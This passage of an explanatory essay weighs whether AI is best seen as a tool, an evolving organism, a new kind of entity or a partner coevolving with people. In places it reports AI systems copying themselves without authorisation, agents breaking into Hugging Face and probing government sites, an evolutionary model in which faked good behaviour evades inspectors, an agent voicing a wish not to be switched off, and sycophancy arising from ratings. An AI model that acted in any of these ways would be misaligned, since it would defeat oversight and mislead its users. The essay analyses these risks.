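In the market that fined mistakes, accuracy rose from 37 per cent to 94 per cent. In the market that charged for output, agents wrote about half as much by the end, and accuracy fell from 37 per cent to 10 per cent. This market did not reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote less tended to get more sums wrong, so selection for brevity also lowered accuracy. In eight of the ten runs of this market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

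Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without payments, in which the program removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant. Rewriting prompts therefore does not by itself explain the collapse.

The experimenters designed the market to meet Lewontin's conditions, and most real customers would stop paying for wrong sums. The agents also became inaccurate, which is very different from becoming deceptive or power-hungry. But the result supports one step in Hendrycks's argument, that a bad trait can spread without anyone wanting it if the people or rules that control copying take no account of it.

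### Who does the copying

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is the better comparison, because developers decide which models to build on and customers decide which ones to keep using. Breeders can choose animals that are docile and obedient. Similarly, fierce competition between AI products need not produce aggressive AI if customers prefer products that follow instructions.

Boudry and Friederich add that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum and that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, and small variations build up over many generations. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors and redesign large parts of a system at once, with some idea of what the changes will do. The more foresight directs the changes, the less the process resembles natural selection in the wild. Boudry and Friederich do agree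 with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if the systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

Hendrycks replies to the comparison with breeding that people who formally control a choice often have little freedom in making it, because a company that picks a safer but weaker system may lose to one that does not. He concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". This is an exaggeration if it means that buyers' preferences make no difference. Farmers who buy sheepdogs compete with other farmers and still want obedient dogs. Hendrycks gives another counterexample when he recommends regulating AI like aviation. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over 20 years, although companies in the industry compete and a regulator has to approve new aircraft. Competition seems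 compatible with safety when somebody can see the dangerous trait and penalise it.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) expresses this as a simple model, in which *m* is the number of copies an AI instance would produce if unconstrained. Aligned behaviour reduces that number by a fraction *c*, while human penalties reduce it by a fraction *π* for a self-directed instance. The aligned instance therefore produces *m*(1 − *c*) copies and the self-directed one *m*(1 − *π*), so aligned behaviour spreads if *π* is larger than *c*. If *m* = 10, *c* = 0.1 and *π* = 0.3, the aligned instance produces nine copies and the self-directed one seven.

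The conclusion assumes that an instance can avoid the penalties only by really benefiting people. The paper therefore also considers types that it calls "display" and "escape". If faking good behaviour reduced an instance's copies by only 5 per cent and inspectors never noticed, the instance would leave 9.5 copies, more than an honest one would, so people may do all the selecting and still not get what they are trying to select.

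### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences on what they call evolvable AI. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. As Boudry explains in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they too distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

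Unlike Boudry, they doubt that breeding will stay safe, for reasons given in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. People have bred animals for traits, such as thicker wool, that did not affect human control over the animals' reproduction. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive or escape its keepers. Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction also selects most strongly for whatever evades it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. A replicator can also be dangerous without being clever. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects.

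Boudry replied in the same journal that the group had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. He is also less worried about the motives of today's systems, and answers the title question of his essay *What Does AI Want?* with "nothing much".

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, respond that breeders of complex AI have to judge it by its behaviour, and that such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, and that some have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not cause this copying. Self-copying alone would not be enough for natural selection, because the copies would also need heritable differences that affected how far they spread. But it would weaken the assumption behind the comparison with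 breeding, that people decide which systems get copied.

The two sides largely agree about the danger of uncontrolled evolution, but they disagree about how near it is and have no agreed way to measure this. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful, but say that regulators cannot act on it without measurable thresholds. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to the checks that organisations already make on AI systems.

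Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI might replace or dominate humans in a new "major transition" in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years. The term usually refers to events in which units that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger individual, as cells did in animals. Some biologists ask whether humans and AI could combine in this way, which would be a different outcome from replacement. How quickly AI products have improved so far is not evidence that either outcome is under way.

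### Spread and gradual displacement

If selection is the main danger, repairing a single faulty system does only limited good, because other variants remain and some may spread faster. On this view, competitive pressure is therefore the first problem to address. A developer that spends six months on extra safety tests, or a business that requires a person to check its agent's work, may fall behind competitors that skip these steps. Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build altruistic AI, less altruistic systems from other developers could outcompete it.

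A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once the public has downloaded a model, nobody can recall every copy. Withdrawal also becomes harder as people come to depend on AI. Hendrycks imagines agents embedding themselves in power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives until switching them off would do serious damage.

He fears that AI will gradually displace people. They might hand over one task after another, with good reasons each time, and eventually find that they could neither manage without AI nor direct it. He compares AI in this scenario to an invasive species and people to the second-class species it displaces. This could happen without a machine ever rebelling. The danger would still differ from a natural hazard such as an asteroid, because for now people do most of the copying.

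The proposed remedies are correspondingly broad. Hendrycks calls for more safety research, for withholding rights from AI systems for the next several decades, and for cooperation among companies and countries to remove the competitive pressure. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Such control would be very hard to achieve now that so many people have copies of capable models. It would also give enormous power to whoever exercised it, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider concentrated power one of the leading risks of AI.

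### From natural to inevitable

Some people conclude that if AI is part of a natural process, nobody can stop it, and a few add that nobody should want to. Hendrycks quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" and sees beauty in being a small part of a larger scheme. He also cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who reports that Google co-founder Larry Page believes digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Hendrycks finds these views alarming and thinks they confuse evolution with progress. Mill had the same complaint about people who use "natural" as praise.

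A process can also be both natural and stoppable. Smallpox evolved by natural selection, and people eradicated it. The example is only partly encouraging, because smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, despite centuries of effort against many others.

The political theorist Langdon Winner's book *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examines the belief that technology follows its own course. Winner took seriously people's sense that they had lost control, but he did not think machines had acquired a will of their own. People design, pay for and adopt new technologies, usually without asking how these will change the way they live. He called this "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. Calling technology autonomous hides these choices and the people who made them. When an executive who is raising billions to build AI calls it inevitable, whether the prediction comes true depends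 partly on his own decisions.

Winner's criticism works well against Kelly's language about what technology wants. It works less well against Hendrycks, who agrees that people make the choices but argues that competition leaves them few good options. Calling a development "inevitable" can mean that no single company could prevent it by stopping, or that all companies together could not. Competition gives some support to the first, weaker claim but none to the second. Hendrycks says that people can "escape and thwart Darwinian logic".

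The training pauses of 2026 are useful evidence on this view. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its rival Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

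These decisions are evidence that competition leaves a company some choice, since both companies interrupted valuable work while they had strong rivals. But the August pauses were short, and each company decided for itself. Competitors did not wait for OpenAI in September either. Google announced a new leading model within a week, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026).

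A short pause by one company need not change the longer trend. In the example of the two office assistants, if variant A stopped growing for a month while B continued, A would reach half the population only about a month and a half later than it otherwise would have. A pause that all the leading developers observed, even though each could gain by breaking it, would be better evidence that the field can stop. Hendrycks points to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that rival countries can agree to limit dangerous technologies, but he describes the cooperation needed for AI as "unprecedented".

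## The view that AI is a separate kind of thing

People who put AI in a category of its own think comparing it with tools or living things is misleading. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a tool may not expect it to flatter its users, and someone who thinks of it as a creature may feel that ending a conversation is like killing it. But being new does not put a thing in a separate category, since the first aeroplane was still an artefact even though it was unlike any earlier machine.

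A third category is useful only if it identifies features that "tool" and "organism" both miss, and supports predictions or duties that they do not. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and AI companies have proposed such a category. Their proposals differ over whether AI is neither natural nor artefactual, both at once, or just a poor fit for either word.

### Living things made on purpose

Since 2001 the German philosopher Nicole Karafyllis has argued for a class of "biofacts", living things that people make on purpose but that exist by growing. Cloned animals and genetically modified crops are examples. She objects to classifying all living things as "nature", and argues that growth is not a reliable sign that something is natural. She instead grades organisms by how far people have interfered with them.

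The class is useful when applied to crops. A modified maize plant has a maker and a purpose, as a tractor does, but it grows on its own after sowing and its pollen can reach the next field. A farmer therefore has to monitor the neighbour's land, a precaution that a tractor does not require.

Karafyllis's concept of the biofact partly fits a trained model. She thinks people make biofacts by provocation, prompting an organism to do something they could not do by hand. Developers likewise start a process that determines the details. But a maize seed grows by itself, whereas a training program changes a model's parameters from outside. A seed is also alive, even when dormant in a gene bank, and can die, while a stored model is a file that anyone with access can copy exactly. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler's phrase for technical objects, "organised inorganic matter", fits a model better,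 but he used it for technical objects in general, including flint tools.

A biofact is both natural and artefactual, so it is a precedent for a mixed category, not a separate one. The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* considers another possibility, that an artefact might acquire the inner source of change that Aristotle found only in natural things. In its example, robots go on a mission of several decades to the asteroid belt. They manage their own resources, leave some members behind to found new colonies, and change their designs to suit new surroundings. Like an ant colony, such a group could flourish or fail to flourish, so people might wrong it by preventing it from flourishing.

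The essay accepts that present systems are far from this. Its introduction, The New Atlantis' *Will AI Be Alive?*, recommends that people act as stewards of such beings, not as their masters or slaves. But the robots would have moved from one existing category to the other, so the example does not require a third category. The move also might not happen at a definite moment. In *The meaning of 'life'*, Dupré (2025) argues that life is a process with vague boundaries, and that nobody is likely to find a strict definition of it.

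### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe language models in a way that fits neither old category well. Like Jaeger, they start from how living things maintain themselves. They hold that an agent must meet three conditions:

- Individuality: it produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Normativity: its need to keep going makes some outcomes good for it and others bad.
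- Interactional asymmetry: it is the main source of its dealings with its surroundings.

A bacterium swimming towards food, which was also Jaeger's example, meets all three conditions. A hospital patient in a nurse's care also gets what is good for them, but through the nurse's actions, so the patient does not meet the third condition.

In this analysis, language models fail the first two conditions. People build and maintain them, and it is hard to say whether the individual would be the parameters, the text passing through them or the computer that runs the model. Nothing a model does keeps it in existence, and people choose the measure of error that guides its training.

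Models partly fail the third condition. A bare model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and it keeps no trace of the exchange. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes to carry out a plan. Developers do something similar when they give a model stored memory, planning steps, checks on its own output, software tools and access to other models. It can then act more independently, though it still doesn't sustain itself or set its own standards.

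Jaeger concluded from similar premises that algorithms are tools. Barandiaran and Almendros think this leaves out too much and call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton". It is an automaton because it carries out long sequences of operations without help but does not set its own ends. It is an interlocutor because it can hold a conversation and because it stands between its users and a vast stock of human writing, like a library that talks.

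Proponents of this view also say that AI produces output structured around purposes it does not have. Suppose a user asks for a letter of complaint. The model puts the fault first, then the evidence, then the demand for a refund, because people who wanted refunds wrote letters in that order. Later training keeps the result within limits that people find acceptable. On this view, AI differs from a hammer, whose shape reflects a purpose but which cannot compose a new series of purposeful steps, and from an animal, which has its own purposes when it acts purposefully.

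Barandiaran and Almendros reject two popular descriptions of language models. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability. Barandiaran and Almendros object that a parrot, unlike a model, is a living agent, and that the phrase leaves out abilities a model has. They also disagree with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls AI "agency without intelligence". They think a model lacks agency but draws on the collective intelligence of the people who wrote its training text.

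Their account also implies that a model can often find a mistake in its own answer if someone asks it to look, but will not notice the mistake otherwise, because nothing is at stake for it. However, newer models that reason in writing often correct themselves without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that this habit comes from training, but then no behaviour would count as evidence of agency, and the classification would be of little use for predicting what a system will do.

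They suggest that the lack of real agency may be a safety feature, since a system that made its own norms could revolt. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without sustaining themselves as a bacterium does, so the missing conditions protect people from at most one kind of danger.

### Categories without sharp edges

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, doubts in *The Space Of Possible Minds* that the old categories were ever sound. He points out that every person starts as a single cell and gradually develops an adult mind, with no clean line between chemistry and thought. In his view, words such as "life" and "machine" have "never been crisp categories" and describe relationships, or ways one system can deal with another.

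His work on frogs helps explain this. A 24-hour treatment can lead a frog to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. The researchers give a signal at the start rather than directing each cell, and the cells build the leg. Someone who thought of the cells only as simple machines might try to control every step and have less success.

Levin wants people to drop the division between natural and artificial, and his reasons count equally against putting AI in a category of its own. He places AI on a continuous range of beings that includes people with cochlear implants and, in future, robots containing human cells. He does not claim that present AI systems have anything like a human mind.

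A category can have vague boundaries and still be useful, as "child" and "adult" show. If categories are meant to tell people how to deal with things, language models may need their own, because their behaviour can be changed in an unusual combination of ways. Developers can adjust a model's parameters directly, as they would a machine's settings, and reward some of its answers during training, as a trainer rewards a dog. Anyone can also ask it in plain words to behave differently, as they would ask a person.

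### How children classify robots

Psychologists have studied whether people are already forming a new category for AI, separately from the question of what AI is. *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011) proposed that robots with humanlike personas may be a new basic kind of being. The developmental version of the hypothesis is that children who grow up with such robots will see them as a single kind of thing rather than a mixture of animal and artefact.

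Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, tested how 90 children thought about a humanoid robot, with 30 children in each of three age groups (9, 12 and 15). Each child spent about 15 minutes with the robot, which showed them an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. An experimenter then interrupted the game and put the robot in a closet while it protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark. Each child then had a 50-minute interview.

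When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14 per cent of the children said yes, 48 per cent said no, and 38 per cent would not choose. One called it "half living, half not". Their moral judgements also fell between those about people and those about things:

| | Robot | Person | Broom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who said it was wrong to put it in a closet | 54% | 98% | 0% |
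| Children whose objection met the study's full test of moral reasoning | 31% | 74% | not reported |

To pass the full test, children had to give a reason such as fairness or harm, and say that the act would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time. About 60 per cent said the robot had feelings and 77 per cent that it could be their friend, but only 11 per cent said nobody should be able to sell it. Kahn and colleagues did not find that the children simply treated the robot as a lesser person.

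A hidden operator was controlling the robot. At the end, the interviewer told the children that another child had suspected this, and 81 per cent disagreed. So the study measured how children classify a machine that seems to have a mind and says that its feelings are hurt. The children might have answered differently if the robot had followed a different script.

The 15-year-olds were also less likely than the younger children to attribute a mind or moral standing to the robot. Children may stop placing robots in an in-between category as they get older, but Kahn and colleagues interviewed each child only once, so they could not tell whether the younger ones would keep their views.

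According to The Psychologist, over 80 per cent of the children in one study talked to a robot dog and gave it commands as often as they did with a real dog, and they were no more willing to say that hitting the robot was all right than hitting a real dog. The researchers suggested a category that was "neither artifact nor living being". But children may object to breaking a robot dog for the same reason that they object to breaking an expensive computer. Severson and Carlson (2010) also raise the possibility that children are pretending, as when a child comforts a doll.

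If robots are changing how children think, children with more experience of robots should classify them differently. *Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life* (Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg, 2022) applies this idea to assistants such as Alexa. It reviews an earlier study of 60 children aged four to seven, in which those with more experience of robots relied less on intelligence and more on psychological traits to tell robots from living things. These children seem to have drawn a sharper distinction between the two. But the sample was small, and children who were already curious about robots may have sought them out. In other research the paper reviews, children wanted a voice assistant to make them laugh but were disturbed by the idea of one that could itself laugh.

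*Extraordinary entities* (Weisman, 2022) makes the main objection to the view that AI is a separate kind of thing. Plants, germs and spirits fell between animate and inanimate before robots did. Young children have always found plants hard to classify, but no one takes this as evidence that plants are historically new.

She also suggests asking which forces people think act on a thing. People are subject to physical, biological, psychological and social forces. Adults tend to explain robots using physics and psychology but not biology, and children often add social forces. This makes the in-between category more informative, because it predicts a particular mistake. If people find it hard to separate psychology from biology, they may expect a robot to work less well at night or be unable to adopt a goal that would destroy it.

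These studies are about people's concepts, and a majority of children could be wrong about what robots are. Most of the studies also involve machines with bodies or voices, so their percentages may not apply to people who use chatbots every day.

### A new entity or a product for people

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution setting out the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. The constitution describes Claude as a novel kind of entity, different from humans, from the robots of science fiction and from earlier AI systems.

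Anthropic therefore wants Claude to consider what ideas such as memory and continuity mean for something like itself, without assuming that its case matches a human's. The company says it is uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and it has committed to preserving the parameters of models it has released. In Claude's constitution, the company still asks Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI, and stresses that Claude came out of the written record of human civilisation and need not feel like an outsider to it.

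Anthropic uses the constitution to train Claude, so Claude's agreement that it is a new kind of entity is not independent evidence that it is one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how customers regard Claude.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, took the opposite position in an August 2025 essay, arguing that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person. He is concerned about what he calls seemingly conscious AI, a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. He thought developers could build one within two or three years with existing techniques, and that many people would then believe it was conscious and campaign for its welfare and rights, perhaps even for legal personhood. Suleyman wants companies to avoid designs that encourage this belief, such as assistants that claim to have feelings.

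Suleyman's essay is about what companies ought to make, not whether AI is new, and in a 2024 talk he had suggested thinking of it as a new digital species. The Robovie study gives him some support, since the designers wrote the protests that may have swayed the children. But training a system to deny having feelings provides no better evidence about whether it has them than training it to claim them. If present systems feel nothing, as Suleyman thinks, his policy would reduce false belief, but if he is wrong, it would make the mistake harder to discover.

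### Misread motives and possible interests

If AI is a separate kind of thing, the first danger is that people will misread it. Suppose an agent writes that it does not want anyone to switch it off. Someone who thinks of it as a tool may ignore this, while someone who thinks of it as a creature may take it for fear. The agent could be repeating a pattern from stories about robots, in which case developers should look at its training. It could also mean that it cannot finish a long task if it stops, as one would expect from Fourie's argument, in which case developers should change the task. Or it could have something like an interest in continuing, which changing the training or the task would not address.

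Borrowed analogies can mislead in more ordinary ways. An employer who catches a clerk stealing can dismiss the clerk and keep the others. If an AI agent steals, every copy of the same model may do the same in the same circumstances, so removing one copy accomplishes little. Barandiaran and Almendros identify a political version of the problem. Powerful people have always depended on others to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Automata that follow instructions in ordinary language could remove this check, and the people with the most computing power would gain the most.

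The third danger is harm to AI systems themselves. Levin notes that people have often made moral mistakes because they could not imagine that those unlike them also understood things. Because AI systems can be copied exactly, one such mistake could affect every running copy. People could also be harmed if they gave up protections or resources for the sake of systems that had no interests. The view makes it urgent to know whether AI systems have interests, but it does not provide a way to find out.

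### Whether "neither" is an empty label

Critics can object that "neither natural nor artefactual" only says what AI is not. "Neither animal nor vegetable" is true of a pebble and of the number seven, and it tells nobody how to handle either of them. A defender can reply that the category marks where old expectations fail, much as a sign on a road warns that the map is out of date. For the reply to work, the defender has to name the expectations:

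| | What people expect of a tool | What people expect of an animal | What happens with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching it off | It makes no difference to the tool | The animal dies | The stored parameters remain, though an agent with a long task may have reason to avoid it |
| Counting it | One object | One body | Many copies can run at once |
| Talk of feelings | None | Cries and movements that selection shaped | Fluent claims or denials, which training can produce either way |
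| Purposes | Those of its maker and user | Its own | Those of its developer and user, and patterns from the purposes of the people who wrote its training text |

The last column identifies real differences, and some of them lead to different precautions. But they apply to language models and the agents that people build from them, not to AI in general. The hospital tool for predicting sepsis does not produce statements about feelings or plan ahead, and people can understand its failures as those of a defective instrument. A category that included both this tool and language models would obscure the differences that justified creating it.

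These features also do not stop a language model from meeting the usual definition of an artefact. Someone could accept every entry in the table and still call language models a new kind of artefact. The case for a separate category is strongest when it is about duties, because people owe nothing to a tool for its own sake. But if an AI system had interests, those interests would give people duties to it, whether or not they had already put it in a new category.

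## How people and technology coevolve

The tool, organism and separate-category views all treat people and AI as separate. Some anthropologists, philosophers and biologists doubt that people and technology have ever been so separate. They describe a process of coevolution, in which two things change each other over time. On this view, our ancestors used tools before they had hands and minds like ours. Using tools changed their bodies and minds, and they then made different tools. AI would be a recent step in this process, and understanding it would require studying its users as well as the machine.

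### Tools before large brains

The French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan (1911–1986) gave the classic account of this coevolution in *Gesture and Speech*, published in 1964 and 1965. Fossils suggested that our ancestors made tools before they developed large brains, not after, as people had commonly assumed. Lenay explains in *Leroi-Gourhan* (2018) that the earliest toolmakers Leroi-Gourhan knew of walked upright and had simple stone tools more than two million years ago, but had tiny brains. Leroi-Gourhan remarked that people had been ready to accept anything except that "it all began with the feet", that is, with walking upright.

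Upright walking freed the hands to carry and use tools. Using tools well required longer series of actions in the right order, so individuals whose brains were better at this had an advantage. Their descendants made more elaborate tools, which favoured still more capable brains. This process depended on early humans having to cope with tools in every generation. A chimpanzee that joins sticks to reach bananas does not start it, because the chimpanzee is solving a single problem.

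Leroi-Gourhan compared brain size with two measures of toolmaking: how many kinds of tool people made and what length of cutting edge they got from a kilogram of flint. For most of prehistory all three rose slowly together, as if tools were part of the body, like claws. After *Homo sapiens* appeared, toolmaking developed much faster than the body.

His explanation was that memory had moved outside the body. A tool remains for the next generation, even when the skill in its maker's head is lost. But the tool alone is not enough to pass on the skill, because holding a stone chopper does not teach anyone to make one. Later toolmakers used some tools to make others and worked in ordered steps that they could pass on. A new technique could then contribute to its own copying, and toolmaking could improve without genetic change.

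Our ancestors began making tools before they had large brains, so they did not need large brains to start. This order does not show that toolmaking caused brains to grow, since a change in diet or group life might have favoured both.

Leroi-Gourhan also thought that physics leaves only a few good ways of doing many jobs. A tuna, a whale and a ship have similar outlines because each has to move through water. This resembles Kelly's argument that the telephone was inevitable, but Leroi-Gourhan gave more weight to local conditions. He argued that a group can invent or borrow the spinning wheel only if it is already in a position to use it.

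### Technical objects between stone and life

While Leroi-Gourhan was mainly interested in what tools did to people, the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon studied how the tools themselves develop. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), he argued that machines become more integrated as inventors improve them. Each part of an early engine does one job and may get in the way of the others. In a later engine, the metal fins that cool a cylinder also strengthen it, so a designer cannot change them for one purpose without affecting the other.

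Simondon called this process concretisation. It makes a machine somewhat more like an organism, whose organs depend on one another. But he thought machines only approach this condition, whereas living things have it from the start.

A trained neural network is highly integrated in this sense, because many of its parameters contribute to several abilities. A developer who adjusts them to improve one ability may damage another. But an integrated machine still depends on people. An engine with well-designed fins needs a mechanic, and a network needs people to supply its computers and power.

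Bernard Stiegler drew on both men in *Technics and Time*, whose first volume appeared in 1994. He placed technical objects between the inert things physicists study and the living things biologists study, and called them "inorganic organized beings" (quoted in Vaccari, 2009, *Unweaving the Program*). A flint blade is inert, but its shape preserves an earlier person's work and affects what the next person can do with it. Nobody could explain the history of blades from the properties of stone alone, or from the biology of the people who used them.

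Stiegler also made a stronger claim than Leroi-Gourhan about human origins. He argued that the human mind and tools formed together, and that each brought the other into existence. He denied that an inner mind came first and then expressed itself in tools.

Johnson, in *The Prehistory of Technology*, criticises Stiegler for writing as if everything essential arrived with the first tools, and for paying little attention to the two million years of different species and techniques that followed. Leroi-Gourhan, by contrast, could treat the first toolmakers as already human in some respects and not yet human in others. Vaccari objects that the first tools were probably bone, wood or found objects rather than flint. He also thinks the argument would work better if Stiegler limited it to media and other technologies that people think with.

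AI would still fall within this narrower version, but so would books. Explaining what AI in particular might do to people requires a more specific theory.

### A merger like the one behind complex cells

The most specific proposal comes from the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, who suggested in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in September 2025 that humans and AI might become a single evolutionary individual. An evolutionary individual is a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole, as it acts on an animal and not just on its separate cells.

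Their main model is the origin of complex cells, the kind that make up animals, plants and fungi. An archaeon and a bacterium, microbes that had lived and reproduced separately, came to live together. Over time they became so dependent on each other that they could only reproduce as one cell.

Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) reproduces Rainey and Hochberg's opening paragraphs, which imagine a worldwide AI system "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". It would advise people, mediate between them and learn from them. People might supply reproduction and energy while AI became the centre for information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes a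 possible result in which humans become parts of an entity that AI coordinates.

The comparison is weak because the archaeon and the bacterium each had a long history of reproducing independently, whereas AI exists because people made it. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, tries to address this by arguing that a new individual could also form when a lineage produces a component from within itself and later comes to inherit it as part of a larger whole. He calls this an autogenic transition.

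His clearest example of a new lineage arising from within is a contagious cancer. A facial tumour that spreads among Tasmanian devils began with the cells of one animal. The cells escaped the controls on their growth, and they now pass from one devil to another and evolve as a separate population. The tumour is a precedent for an organism giving rise to a separate lineage, but not for a partnership between the two, because the tumour is a parasite.

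### What would make a pair an individual

Rainey's 2026 paper sets out tests for whether a person and an AI system count as one evolutionary individual. The combination itself would have to meet Lewontin's conditions, which means it would have to vary, reproduce and pass on its organisation in ways that let selection act on it. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper "does not predict that this will happen".

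| Test | What happens now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs vary | People use different AI systems, with different settings and stored histories | Relatively little, although many pairs contain the same model |
| Pairs reproduce | People have children, and companies separately train new models | An event in which one pair gives rise to another pair |
| New pairs resemble the old | Some children receive a parent's phone, apps or subscriptions | A reliable way of passing on what the parent's AI system has learned |
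| Inherited differences affect success | AI systems influence whom people meet and what jobs they get | Evidence that some kinds of pair leave more descendant pairs than others |

Present use of AI fails the tests, mainly on reproduction and inheritance. Rainey says current language models broadly fit a description of AI that persists without offspring. Developers carry improvements from one version into the next, but this does not produce a lineage of people joined to their AI systems. AI without offspring could still change the conditions in which people live and reproduce.

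He considers two ways of meeting the tests. In one, AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, as in the scenarios of uncontrolled selection, and then form partnerships with people. In the other, children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already described how this might work. A law would require everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Suppose one family's device had learned to give unusually good medical advice. If more of that family's children survived and inherited the advice, the combination of family and device would spread.

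A rule imposed from outside would be enough to start this process, even if AI never entered the human genome. Rainey's team showed how in an experiment with bacteria. They mixed two strains of the same species in 60 small wells. One strain glowed red and the other green, so an equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the team discarded half of the mixtures and used each survivor to start two new ones.

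When the team picked survivors at random, the green strain outgrew the red one and took over every mixture within 35 rounds. Both strains persisted when the team picked the yellowest mixtures. By imposing this rule, the researchers made selection act on the mixture, despite the green strain's faster growth. Rainey expects that longer selection would favour bacteria that kept the balance without the rule.

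The 35 rounds took 70 days, but 35 human generations of 28 years each would take 980 years. Throughout that time, someone would have to enforce the inheritance rule while AI technology changed beyond recognition. Rainey's 2023 description of such a transition as "imminently realizable" is believable only for its first steps. People could come to depend on AI much sooner through habit and learning, without the two ever forming an evolutionary individual.

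Businesses might meet the tests faster than families. Firms vary and compete, but they do not usually have offspring. Rainey suggests that this could change if an AI system held all of a firm's routines, knowledge, staff training and decisions. The owners could copy the system to a new site and hire people to work with it, and the new firm would resemble its parent. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that copied themselves well, and staff who followed the system's instructions would be more likely to keep their jobs. Restaurant chains already do some of this with manuals, and it is an open question how much more of a firm an AI system could copy.

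If a new individual formed, the people in it might not control it. In the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could similarly end up essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

Hochberg says in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's announcement that such a change need not be threatening. In past transitions, the parts lost some autonomy but formed more complex and stable kinds of organisation. That is true of cells, but a stable whole does not necessarily benefit its parts. For example, an ant colony can thrive while most of its ants never reproduce.

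### A feedback loop step by step

People and AI can change each other without becoming one individual. In *Human-AI Coevolution* (2025), Dino Pedreschi and colleagues describe how this happens, focusing on assistants and recommender systems (programs that choose which songs, videos or products to show someone). Developers train these systems on users' choices, and the systems then influence what users choose next.

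Consider an invented music service whose listeners divide equally between those who prefer song A and those who prefer song B.

1. In January, by chance, song A gets 52 per cent of the plays.
2. The service trains its recommender on these plays, and the recommender puts A at the top of everyone's screen.
3. In February, 40 per cent of plays go to whatever is at the top. The other 60 per cent follow the listeners' own tastes and divide equally. Song A therefore gets 40 + 30 = 70 per cent.
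4. The service trains the next version on February's plays, which make A look far more popular than it is.

If tastes stay the same, A's share settles at 70 per cent. If the service then stopped recommending A, its share would fall back to about half. People have changed the system, which has so far changed their behaviour but not their tastes.

Suppose that each month of hearing A also converts a tenth of the listeners who still prefer B. After February, 55 per cent of listeners prefer A, and after March 59.5 per cent do. If the service then stopped recommending A, A's share would fall only to about 60 per cent. The system and the listeners have changed each other, although nobody at the service set out to promote A. The service also cannot tell from the record of plays which listeners always liked A and which came to like it.

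A chatbot can be part of a slower loop. Someone uses it to write a job application, likes some of its phrases and uses them again in articles on the web. A developer collects the articles to train a later model, which learns the phrases as examples of human writing. Ratings can form another loop. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and a developer rewards the model for high ratings, the next version will agree with users more often. Users may then become less accustomed to hearing objections.

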